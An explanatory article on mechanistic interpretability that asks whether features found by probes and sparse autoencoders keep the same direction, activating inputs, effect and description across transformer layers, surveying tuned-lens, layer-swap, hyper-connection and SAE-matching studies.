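# Do Learned Features Keep the Same Meaning Across the Layers of a Transformer?

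## The residual stream, learned features and four tests of sameness

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer in a stack then updates the vector, and the model uses the final vector to predict the next token. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what these vectors represent and how the layers compute with them. Researchers in the field usually look for *features*, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". On the most common account, a feature is a direction in the space of vectors, and the further a vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

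Most tools for finding features work on one layer at a time, so a forty-layer model yields forty separate lists with many entries that look alike. Researchers then have to decide whether, for example, the French feature at layer 10 and the French feature at layer 30 are the same feature. The answer depends partly on evidence and partly on what "the same" means. Researchers use the phrase in at least four ways, and two features can be the same by one definition but different by another.

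### One running vector

Each layer has two parts. Attention consists of heads that work in parallel and copy information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of neurons, then processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, so that the update for a single token, in the form that *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives, is

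h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

where h(l) is the token's vector at layer l. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream*. At any depth it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Layers also read from the stream by a linear projection, leaving aside a normalisation step. One can therefore multiply the output matrix of an early layer by the input matrix of a much later one and obtain "virtual weights", which describe how far the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote.

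The equation gives a reason to expect features to keep their directions, because nothing in it rotates or shrinks h(l). If layer 3 adds a vector v, v is still in the sum at layer 30 unless a layer in between adds something that cancels it. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found such a mechanism, in which early layers write a feature into a subspace of only a few dimensions and later layers read it from there.

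Information written to the stream persists by default, but later layers can remove it. Space in the stream is scarce. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a fifty-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some heads and neurons free up room by reading a piece of information and writing its negative. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, observed this in a four-layer model. They tracked the output of one head in the first layer. Nearly all of it was still in the stream after the second layer, but only about 12% remained after the attention heads of the third. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 90% of it.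 When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from those six heads, 91% of it survived, so the six heads were responding to the output they removed. This result covers only one head in a tiny model, but it shows that the additive equation allows information to persist without guaranteeing that it will.

The length of the residual stream vector also grows exponentially over the layers in several models, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). A contribution of fixed length therefore makes up a smaller and smaller share of the vector, even if no layer changes that contribution.

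### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Models seem to represent far more features than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*. This makes features harder to find than if each had its own dimension. A space of m dimensions can hold at most m directions at right angles to each other, so with more than m features, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up traces of others.

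This can work well when few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, at strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the features' strengths exactly. If all three are active at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, which is the same result as when no feature is active.

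A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to undo superposition by learning a large dictionary of directions and rebuilding each vector from a handful of them. Take x as the residual stream vector at one layer, after rescaling. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the SAE computes

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

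x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each i is one *latent*, a unit of the dictionary. Its encoder direction eᵢ determines how strongly it responds to x, and ReLU turns negative responses into zero. Its decoder direction dᵢ is what it contributes to the reconstruction x̂. A latent is something the dictionary learned, and it may or may not match a feature the model uses, though many papers call latents "features".

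Training minimises, on average over many tokens,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared term penalises reconstruction error. The other term penalises activity, and λ sets its weight relative to the squared term. Each fᵢ is multiplied by the length of dᵢ because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate.

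The activity penalty has a side effect: it pushes down the strength of latents that ought to be active, so the SAE systematically underestimates them. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, the TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty. It computes all the responses, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero:

f(x) = TopK(W(x − b))

where the rows of W are the encoder directions.

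Researchers usually judge an SAE by three scores. The first is the number of active latents per token, often written L0. The second is the reconstruction error, the share of the variance in x that x̂ misses. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents; on average, fewer than 300 were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The third score is the *cross-entropy increase*. Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The increase is the model's cross-entropy when x̂ replaces x, minus its original cross-entropy. Even a small reconstruction error can raise cross-entropy a lot if the missing part lies along a direction that later layers depend on.

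Good scores do not show that an SAE has found the model's own features. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, where two SAE variants explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only 3 of the directions. The plain TopK variant recovered 99.9% of them on the same data. So when dictionaries at layers 10 and 30 disagree, the model may have changed its representation, or the two training runs may have divided similar information into different features.

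### Four senses of "the same"

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) explicitly distinguishes two definitions of when a feature is the same across layers. Yun and colleagues had earlier fitted a single dictionary to all layers, so a feature counts as the same wherever it has the same direction. A crosscoder is a dictionary that reads several layers at once and rebuilds each with its own decoder. Its definition of sameness is based on whether a feature is active on the same data.

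One test is whether a feature keeps the **same direction**. The usual measure is the cosine between two decoder directions or two probe directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It takes very little computation. There is good evidence that directions for a single concept often fail this test. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, estimated directions for 17 concepts at every layer of 29 models. The mean cosine between a concept's directions at the start and end of the layers where it takes shape was 0.285, while estimation noise alone would have left it near 0.970. Henry obtained each direction by averaging the vectors of sentences that express a concept and subtracting the average for matched sentences that do not. This method keeps the sentence labels fixed from layer to layer, but the model may represent different things about those sentences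 at different depths. Some of the rotation may come from this, and some from one thing changing its direction.

**Same activating inputs.** This test checks whether the two latents are active on the same tokens, and about as strongly, across a large body of text. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, favour a version of it because decoder directions from distant layers come from dictionaries trained to rebuild quite different sets of vectors. The result depends on the text, so two features that always occur together in the sample will look like the same feature.

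**Same effect.** This test removes or adds the feature at each layer and compares the effects on later computation and the output. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, shows that latents matched by direction can often differ in effect, even within one layer. Li trained several SAEs on one layer of an image model, differing only in their random seed, and paired their latents by decoder direction. Li then removed each latent in a pair and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. Directions still helped predict which pairs passed. A rule that required a very close match of decoder directions and a fairly close match of encoder directions was wrong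 for at most 3.4% of pairs. However, the rule had the advantage of comparing latents in the same layer, which feed into the same later computation, unlike latents at layers 10 and 30.

**Same description.** Two latents pass this test if their labels agree. A person, or now usually another language model, writes each label after reading the text that activates the latent. This is the easiest of the four tests to pass by accident. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to separate true statements from false ones. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on plain factual statements. But probes from layers 4 to 10 classified true negated statements (those containing "not") as false and false ones as true, while probes from the middle layers classified both plain and negated statements correctly. One could label all of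 these directions "truth", but the early ones must track something else, perhaps whether the things a sentence mentions belong together.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and let f be the strength of the feature "this token is inside a quotation". On four tokens, f is 0, 2, 0 and 1. At layer 1 the model stores f along (1,0), so the four vectors are (0,0), (2,0), (0,0) and (1,0). The MLP before layer 2 reads the first coordinate and adds (−f, f). The vectors become (0,0), (0,2), (0,0) and (0,1), so the feature now points along (0,1).

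The strengths at the two layers match on every token, so this is one feature if we compare activating inputs, but two if we compare directions, because the cosine between (1,0) and (0,1) is 0. To compare effects, suppose all later layers read only the second coordinate. Deleting the feature at layer 1 leaves the MLP nothing to copy, and deleting it at layer 2 removes the copy. The later layers read zeros in both cases, so by this test it is one feature. Now suppose an attention head also reads the first coordinate at layer 1 and passes information to a later token. Deleting the feature at layer 1 removes that information too, but deleting it at layer 2 does not, so the effects differ.

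A formula from Li puts numbers on part of this. Write c for the cosine of the two decoder directions, ρ for the cosine between the two latents' strengths across tokens, and r for the ratio of their overall strengths. Expanding the square shows that the squared difference between what the two latents add to the stream, relative to the size of the first contribution, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Two identical latents have r = c = ρ = 1 and score 0. The quotation feature has r = ρ = 1 and c = 0, and scores 2. A latent that never fires has r = 0 and scores 1. The score compares what latents add to the stream, so the layer-2 version is a worse match for the layer-1 version than a latent that never fires, even though later layers may treat the two versions alike. Li uses the formula within one layer, where it makes good sense, but across layers it counts every change of direction as an error.

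In the converse case, the direction stays the same and the content changes. Attention brings in a second feature g, "the subject of this sentence is plural", with strengths 1, 0, 1 and 0. The layer clears the first coordinate and writes g there, so the layer 2 vectors are (1,0), (0,0), (1,0) and (0,0). A dictionary trained at either layer would contain a latent with decoder direction (1,0), and the cosine between the two would be 1, but the two latents never fire on the same token. The head that Janiak and colleagues studied provides half of a real example, because later layers clear a direction, but what moved into the free space is unknown. Li built a full example within a single layer by keeping every decoder direction of an SAE and shuffling the encoders among the latents. Every pair had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, and none passed the test of effect.

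| Test | Feature moves from (1,0) to (0,1) | Another feature takes over (1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Two features | One feature |
| Activating inputs | One feature | Two features |
| Effect of removal | One, unless something used the old direction in between | Two features |
| Description | One feature | Two, if someone checks examples at both layers |

### Which sense a task needs

A probe can be reused at another layer only if the feature keeps the same direction. In the first example above, a probe along (1,0) works at layer 1 but reads zero on every token at layer 2, even though the model has kept the information. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained probes at 20 layers of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. From about layer 26 onwards, a probe trained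 at any layer predicted well at any other in that range. Between early and late layers, the directions were nearly orthogonal and probes transferred poorly. Even if the direction stays the same, an alarm threshold set at one layer may be wrong at the next, because the stream's magnitude grows with depth. The direction can also depend on the prompt. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, compared the directions that separate true from false statements when a model is told to lie and when it is told to be honest, and found that the two turn away from each other across the layers.

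Steering, which means adding a direction to the stream to change what the model does, depends on the direction's effect. At layer 23, Gilg and colleagues raised the rate at which Gemma chose a task from about 1% to about 99% by adding their direction to that task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's. Steering worked mainly in layers 17 to 26, although the preference remained easy to read in much later layers. Their probes read the token that ends the user's message, while the steering acted on the task tokens. Steering probably has less effect in later layers because the model has already extracted the information it uses from the task tokens. A direction can therefore be stable from layer 30 to layer 50 but useless for steering at both.

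Similar effects can also have different causes. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), steering vectors trained at different layers improved a model's reasoning by similar amounts. But the shift that an early vector produced at a later layer was nearly orthogonal to the vector trained there, so the early vectors do not turn into the later ones as they pass through the network. The study concludes that different layers rely on different mechanisms. Comparing benchmark scores is a coarse form of the effect test, and Li's comparison of the whole output is stricter.

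Duplicate latents cause a different problem for circuit tracing, the attempt to map which features cause which. Lindsey and colleagues imagine two features that persist over several layers and combine into a third. Separate SAEs would show 13 latents with many connections, most of which mean only that a feature causes itself one layer later. Merging latents that fire on the same inputs leaves three features and a readable graph. Activating inputs are the natural criterion for this purpose, since changes of direction would clutter the graph. But if a feature's direction changed, some component rewrote it, as the MLP did in the two-dimensional example, and the merged graph leaves that component out. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the causal relationships in such a graph probably differ from those in the model, so anyone who wants to draw causal conclusions from it has to test effects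 as well.

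## Checking whether the layers share one coordinate system

Comparing features by direction only makes sense if the layers share one coordinate system, so that a direction means the same thing at every layer. The additive update makes this plausible but does not guarantee it. Several tests of this need no dictionary, so researchers can run them before deciding what kind to train.

### Comparing whole vectors

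The simplest check is to compute the cosine between a token's vector at one layer and its vector at the next. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) did this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, using 10 million tokens and several sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models. Vectors at adjacent layers were fairly similar, and the mean cosine rose with model size. The researchers had expected this, assuming that each layer of a larger model changes the residual stream less.

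Before taking cosines, they subtracted each layer's average vector. This matters because token vectors often share a large common part that carries no information about any particular token. Suppose two vectors have token-specific parts of length 1, at right angles to each other, and share a common part of length 3, at right angles to both. Their cosine is 9/10, even though the cosine of their token-specific parts is 0. The cosine also ignores the vectors' lengths, which grew with depth in these models too.

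If a few coordinates vary far more than all the others, they dominate any comparison between layers, even after the mean is subtracted. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) compared the layers of Pythia 12B by their covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate varies across tokens and which coordinates vary together. Two outlier coordinates appear around layer 4 and dominate the comparison. With those two removed, the matrices grow steadily less alike as the distance between layers increases. This suggests but does not prove that the coordinates drift, because the covariance would also change if every feature kept its direction but some became stronger or more common with depth.

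Even a very high cosine between whole vectors is weak evidence about individual features. If a vector is the sum of 32 equally strong features, all at right angles to each other, and the next layer moves one of them to a new direction at right angles to all 32, the cosine between the old and new vectors is still 31/32, or about 0.97. Small changes also add up. If each layer leaves a cosine of 0.95 and turns the vector in a new direction each time, the cosine after 24 layers is about 0.29. The cosine can also be low when no feature has moved. If a layer leaves every existing feature alone but adds new content of the same total length, at right angles to the old, the cosine is only 0.71.

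Measurements of single concepts show that a concept's direction can change between neighbouring layers even though the layers' vectors are very similar. Henry measured the cosine between a concept's directions at neighbouring layers, within the layers where the concept takes shape, and found that the lowest value averaged about 0.62. Some of that change is estimation noise, because Henry estimated the direction separately at each layer. The noise is probably greatest in the early layers, where the concept is still faint. Lawson and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they trained one SAE on all layers at once. For any single token, most latents were active at only one layer, despite the similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors.

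### Reading predictions from the middle of the model

A more demanding check uses the one place where the meaning of a direction is known. To make its prediction, the model normalises the last layer's vector and multiplies it by an output matrix W, which has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The *logit lens*, which dates from 2020, applies the same operation to an earlier layer:

LogitLens(h(l)) = LayerNorm(h(l)) W

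The final vector is h(l) plus everything the later layers add, so the lens amounts to setting those additions to zero. It gives sensible results only if layer l already represents a likely next token along the direction that W assigns to it.

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, where the predictions from successive layers approach the final one more or less steadily. It fails on several other models. Belrose and colleagues could not get interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction at more than half of the layers was often the most recent input token, which is rarely a plausible continuation.

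The lens also gives some tokens too much probability on average and others too little. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The bias was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By comparison, the KL divergence between the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times the size, is 0.0068 bits.

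Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the *tuned lens*, gives every layer its own learned correction:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) h(l) + b(l))

Here A(l) is a square matrix and b(l) a vector. The matrix is meant to translate the coordinates of layer l into those of the last layer, and the vector compensates for the average of what the later layers would have added. Training leaves the model frozen and adjusts only A and b so that the lens's prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The target is the model's output rather than the true next token, so training does not reward the lens for learning information that the model lacks. The matrix starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and a penalty pulls it back toward the identity, so it moves away only where that improves the match.

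The corrected predictions were much better and far less biased in every model family tested. The tuned lens also seems to rely on information that the model uses. Belrose and colleagues searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed the same directions from the model. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

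A map for each layer does much better than none, but this may be because A(l) approximates the computation in later layers, not because each layer has its own coordinates. Suppose that layer 10 represents "the last word was *New*", and that later layers use this to predict "York". If that step is roughly linear, the best A(10) will send the "New" direction to the "York" direction, even if the "New" feature keeps its direction in every later layer. The need for a map therefore shows that the stream changes between layer l and the output in a way that a matrix can approximate, but it doesn't distinguish features that have changed direction from computation in later layers.

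Using one layer's map at another layer gives a cleaner comparison. Belrose and colleagues did this for every pair of layers in Pythia 12B and measured how much the lens's cross-entropy rose. The increases were mostly small, especially between neighbouring layers, and were larger when the layers' covariance matrices were less similar (the rank correlation between similarity and increase was −0.78). Maps trained on layers that have the two outlier coordinates did badly on the earliest layers, which lack them, but maps trained on the earliest layers did better on the layers that have them. This model's coordinates therefore appear to change gradually over most of its depth, with at least one abrupt change near the start.

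### Why a linear map is weaker evidence than identity

If two layers share coordinates, a probe trained on one can be used on the other unchanged. If the layers are related only by a linear map, we have to find that map before we can use the probe, because the feature may point in any direction in the second layer. In the earlier quotation example, rotating the first layer's vectors by 90 degrees gives the second layer's vectors exactly, but the probe trained on the first layer fails on the second.

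Linear maps are also very flexible. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a square matrix has almost 17 million adjustable entries. Belrose and colleagues point to earlier work on *model stitching*, in which researchers connect the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another and train only a matrix and a constant vector to join them. The stitched network loses little performance even when the two original networks were trained independently. Nothing in that training ties their coordinates together, so a successful linear map between two layers of a single model is weak evidence that the layers share coordinates. It does show that the two layers hold similar information in a form that linear operations can extract.

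Several kinds of map lie between the identity and an arbitrary matrix, and they affect features differently. If the layers differ only in scale, every feature keeps its direction and only thresholds need adjusting. If one layer is a rotation of the other, directions change but the angles between features do not, so groups of related features stay together. A general matrix can also stretch some directions and shrink others, so two features that are easy to tell apart at one layer may nearly coincide at the next, and some may disappear. Fitting all of these maps to the same data and comparing their errors on fresh text would be much more informative than fitting the general matrix alone.

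The tuned lens is trained only to match the model's next-token prediction, so its matrix can distort or discard any feature that doesn't affect that prediction. Even a lens that matched perfectly could be useless for translating, say, a feature that marks the author's nationality. Lawson and colleagues also tried passing each layer's vectors through its tuned-lens map before training their SAE, and found that most latents were still active at a single layer for any given token. The lens's training target may be part of the reason.

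### Deleting and swapping layers

Interventions test whether layers can use each other's coordinates. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, altered four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models in two ways, without retraining them. They either deleted a single layer, so that the stream passed straight from the layer before it to the layer after, or swapped two neighbouring layers, running layer l+1 before layer l. They then counted how often, over a million tokens of text, the altered model's most likely next token matched the intact model's.

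The altered models kept 72–95% of the original top predictions, but the damage depended on the layer. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was about as bad in some models, but did less damage in the GPT-2 models. Both changes did little harm in the middle layers, where swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

If each middle layer put the stream into new coordinates that only the next layer could use, removing one would leave every later layer with unusable input. The results rule this out for the middle of these models. The coordinates could still drift slowly, because each intervention shifts a layer's input by only one or two layers, and a rotation too small to matter over one layer may be large over twenty. The top prediction is also a coarse measure, because models contain redundant pathways and later layers sometimes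 compensate for damage. A feature could therefore become unreadable without changing the most likely token.

Lad and colleagues found more direct evidence by comparing the outputs of attention and the MLP before and after a swap in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B. Most components produced much the same output in their new position. In the first half of the model, however, an MLP that ran one place early produced something closer to the usual output of the layer it had replaced than to its own. Neighbouring MLPs there seem to do overlapping work and produce outputs in similar directions, which would be hard without roughly common coordinates. In the second half, a moved MLP's output was almost at right angles to that of the layer it had replaced. This need not mean that the coordinates differ, since two specialised layers can add different features to the same space.

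Lad and colleagues also compared layers by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two layers agree on which tokens are similar to each other. The layers fell into blocks, with high CKA scores between layers in the same block. This is weak evidence for shared coordinates, because rotating all of a layer's vectors leaves its CKA scores unchanged, so two layers in one block could store the same information in different directions.

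From these and other measurements, which in the 2025 revision also cover Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, they propose that transformers work in four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine the pieces of a word or name into one representation | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens; deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of the meaning in context | Probes for the sense of an ambiguous word improve until about mid-depth, while the logit lens still shows no confident prediction |
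| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common; the logit lens approaches the final prediction |
| Residual sharpening | Remove what is no longer needed and narrow the choice | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them; MLP outputs are at their longest |

On this account, the first layer extends the embedding, the table that gives each token its starting vector. It converts that vector from the embedding's coordinates to those of the residual stream. If so, features should carry over best between the middle layers, and poorly from the first layer or into the last.

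Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are approximate, since one layer can belong to several stages and different tokens may take different routes. The boundary between the second and third stages also depends partly on the logit lens. If the lens gives an unconfident reading at a middle layer, that layer may not yet encode a clear prediction, or it may encode one in coordinates that the output matrix does not share. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens found sensible predictions well before the logit lens did, so some models may form predictions earlier than the stages suggest.

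### Using a probe or steering vector at another layer

The most relevant test for a particular feature is to take a direction found at one layer and use it at another. The results depend on the starting layer and the distance between the two layers. For instance, the preference probes of Gilg and colleagues transferred well among late layers but poorly between early and late ones.

Henry measured single-layer steps across many more models and concepts. Henry divided each model's depth into regions, each around a layer where sentences with and without the concept are especially easy to tell apart, then compared the concept's direction at the end of a region with its direction one layer later. Over 598 such steps the mean cosine was 0.828, and about half of the steps exceeded 0.85. The mean rose from 0.814 for the shallowest region in a model to 0.905 for the fourth, though only 12 cases had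 a fourth region. The overall mean excludes regions that end at the model's last layer, where there is no next layer and the calculation compares a direction with itself. Including them would raise it to 0.906. Henry did not test whether a direction lasts from the end of a region to the output.

A direction is still usable at a cosine of 0.83. When Henry removed the concept's direction just after a region, the separation between the two groups of sentences fell by 66% on average, compared with less than 0.1% for a random direction. Removing it there also worked better than removing the direction found at the region's peak in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept. This advantage came from intervening late, rather than from waiting until the direction had stopped turning. When Henry compared these layers with others at similar depth, they gave better results in only 263 of the 493 combinations,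 which is no better than chance. Intervening late plausibly works better because the model has fewer layers left in which to rebuild the concept.

This makes transfer experiments with steering hard to interpret. If a vector from layer 15 has less effect at layer 25, the feature may have changed direction, the model may already have used the information, or the vector may be too short relative to the stream, which is longer at that depth. Only the last problem is easy to fix. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) multiply each steering vector by the average length of the stream at the layer where they add it, so a given strength is the same proportion of the stream's average length in every model.

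Their experiment also shows that researchers can avoid the transfer problem by finding and applying latents at the same layer. They fine-tuned three models on facts the models had not known, which made the models worse at recalling facts they did know. They then looked for SAE latents whose activity rose or fell steadily with the share of new facts in the training data. Adding or subtracting the decoder direction of a single latent recovered part of the lost accuracy. Because they found and applied the latents at the same middle layer, the result does not depend on shared coordinates or provide evidence for them.

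A probe for one feature may keep working at a later layer because a correlated feature has taken over its direction. Testing the probe on examples where the correlation doesn't hold, such as the negated statements that misled the early truth probes, can reveal this. It also helps to report how well the probe ranks examples separately from its accuracy at the old threshold, because a change of scale can lower the accuracy without affecting the ranking.

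### Several parallel streams

All of these checks assume a single residual stream. *Hyper-connections*, an architecture from 2024, replace it with several streams that run side by side. If X(l) is a table with one row per stream, a layer computes

X(l+1) = M X(l) + wᵀ F(r X(l))

where F is the layer's attention or MLP. The weights r determine how much F reads from each stream, the weights w determine how much of its output goes to each, and the matrix M mixes the streams with one another. All three depend on the token. An ordinary transformer is the case with one stream and all weights equal to 1.

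The mixing removes the original reason to expect features to stay the same across layers, because every later M acts on any vector v that an early layer writes. M combines whole streams without rotating the coordinates inside them, so v keeps its direction within each stream but spreads across streams. Suppose v starts in the first of two streams, and M leaves 70% of it there and moves 30% to the second. A probe on the first stream now measures a weaker feature. In a dictionary that treats both streams as one long vector, the feature's direction changes from (v, 0) to that of (0.7v, 0.3v), and the cosine between the two is about 0.92.

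In practice, small models appear to make little use of this freedom. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) studied small language models with four streams, in a variant that keeps the mixing stable by making each row and column of M sum to 1. The streams mixed substantially in the earliest layers, but deeper in the model M was often close to the identity. Training the models with M fixed to the identity in all but every sixth position barely changed perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) on the main validation text. It went from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one, though the large model did clearly worse on one other dataset.

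One stream also became dominant, in that the layers read mainly from it and wrote mainly to it, and its vectors grew much longer than those of the others. Alimaskina and colleagues trained crosscoders on the four streams at every second layer and assigned each feature to the stream where its decoder vector was longest. Most features belonged to the dominant stream from layer 4 onwards, but to a different stream before that. The single-stream checks should therefore still work on these models' dominant stream after the first few layers, but a test that followed only that stream from the start would miss much of what the early layers represent.

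That convenience may not last, because the imbalance seems to waste capacity. All four streams begin as identical copies, and Alimaskina and colleagues suspect that a small early advantage for one of them reinforces itself. Giving each copy slightly different learned scales at the start reduced the imbalance and lowered the large model's perplexity from 24.51 to 24.29, or from 24.61 to 22.78 in a related variant. With this change, fixing M to the identity tended to hurt performance more, which suggests that the models had begun to use the mixing. To identify a feature across the layers of such models, a test would have to track how the feature is distributed over the streams as well as its direction within a stream.

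## Matching features between dictionaries trained one layer at a time

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, and the latents in each SAE are in an arbitrary order, so latent 500 at layer 10 has no special connection to latent 500 at layer 11. To follow a feature through the model, researchers therefore have to pair latents from different SAEs by comparing either the SAEs' weights or the tokens on which the latents are active. Comparing weights requires no text but depends on the layers sharing coordinates. Comparing activations avoids that dependence but takes much more computation.

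### Pairing latents by their weights

*SAE Match*, which Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov introduced in *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), treats pairing as an assignment problem. Every latent at layer A gets exactly one partner at layer B, no two latents share a partner, and a solver finds the set of pairs with the smallest total

Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − d′π(i)‖²

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i at layer A and d′π(i) is that of its partner at layer B. Expanding each square gives the two squared lengths minus 2 dᵢ · d′π(i). The squared lengths add up to the same total for every possible pairing, so the solver is in effect maximising the sum of the dot products. If all the directions have length 1, that is the sum of the cosines.

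The full method also compares encoder directions and biases, but the quality of the matches seems to depend mostly on the decoder directions. In a test between layers 19 and 20 of Google's Gemma 2, decoder directions alone gave matches about as good as the full method, while encoder directions alone did poorly.

Decoder directions of similar length don't show how strongly each latent typically fires. The SAEs for Gemma 2 learn a threshold θ for each latent and set any response below it to zero. These thresholds rise with depth, roughly tracking the norm of the residual stream. *Folding* moves this information into the decoder directions by dividing each latent's encoder weights and bias by θ and multiplying its decoder direction by θ. Every threshold then becomes 1, and the SAE's output stays the same.

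For example, two latents with decoder columns of length 1 and thresholds of 2 and 5 have columns of lengths 2 and 5 after folding. If the first latent's activation was 6 before folding, it added a vector of length 6 to the reconstruction. After folding, its activation is 3 and its column has length 2, so it adds the same vector.

Folding can change which pairs the solver chooses, because the dot product of two folded columns is their cosine multiplied by both thresholds. Suppose each layer has one latent with threshold 2 and one with threshold 5, and all the cosines between the layers equal some positive number c. Without folding, the two possible pairings tie. With folding, pairing latents with equal thresholds scores 4c + 25c = 29c, while pairing latents with unequal thresholds scores 10c + 10c = 20c. Folding thus favours partners that contribute on a similar scale.

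The evidence that folding improves matching is mixed. Balagansky and colleagues found a smaller squared error with folding, but they measured the error on folded weights, which is what the folded version minimises. Their stronger evidence is that a language model rated the folded pairs as closer in meaning. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by a team that included two of the same researchers, found that folding hardly affected the pairs chosen between layers 14 and 15 unless the comparison included the encoder biases. Folding mainly helped after matching, by putting activations on the right scale for the next layer's decoder. The team also got better reconstructions by giving each latent the partner with the highest decoder cosine and allowing several latents to share a partner.

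SAE Match can match distant layers by composing matches between neighbouring ones, finding a latent's partner at the next layer, then that partner's partner, and so on. Errors accumulate. If each step were right 90% of the time and errors were never corrected, only 59% of chains would still be right after five steps. Balagansky and colleagues started from layers 10, 12 and 20 and found that the matched latents' meanings gradually diverged but stayed noticeably similar for about five layers. Composed matches did about as well as direct ones over short distances, especially in later layers, but did worse over longer distances.

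### What the Gemma 2 matches are worth

For each experiment, Balagansky and colleagues followed 100 paths through 16 layers and collected about 1,600 judgments from a language model. The model was given short descriptions of two matched latents, which a language model had also written, and classified their meanings as the same, possibly similar or different. "Same" judgments were close to zero in the early layers and began to rise only after layer 10.

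Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame uneven sparsity. In layers 0 to 5, the average number of active latents per token is 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68. An SAE that uses 125 latents per token must divide the information differently from one that uses 59, so many latents will have no exact counterpart. When the researchers chose SAEs with more even sparsity, the matches explained more of the variance in the next layer's vectors, but they did not repeat the language-model judgments on those SAEs. Sparsity also cannot be the whole explanation, because "same" verdicts are still rare from layer 5 to layer 10, where the number of active latents stays between 68 and 77.

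Poor descriptions may account for some of the rest. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that early latents respond to a wider mix of things, which makes them hard to describe. They also measured how often two matched latents fire together. This score was low in the early layers too, but it stayed above zero, so some of the pairs the judge rejected were probably real matches.

The judge can also wrongly accept a pair of latents because both descriptions are broad. Its instructions gave "words related to data labeling and classification" and "various types of labels or identifiers used in a structured format" as an example of matching descriptions. The rise after layer 10 could therefore reflect better matching, clearer descriptions, or latents whose topics are easier to name in general terms.

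Balagansky and colleagues also tried using the matches in place of a layer. They encoded the stream at layer t, moved each latent's activation to its match at layer t+1, decoded it there, and skipped the computation in between. From layer 10 onwards, this raised cross-entropy only slightly. But passing on layer t's own reconstruction, without any matching, worked at least as well. The result therefore mainly confirms that skipping a layer does little harm to the model's predictions, as Lad and colleagues found when they deleted layers from other models.

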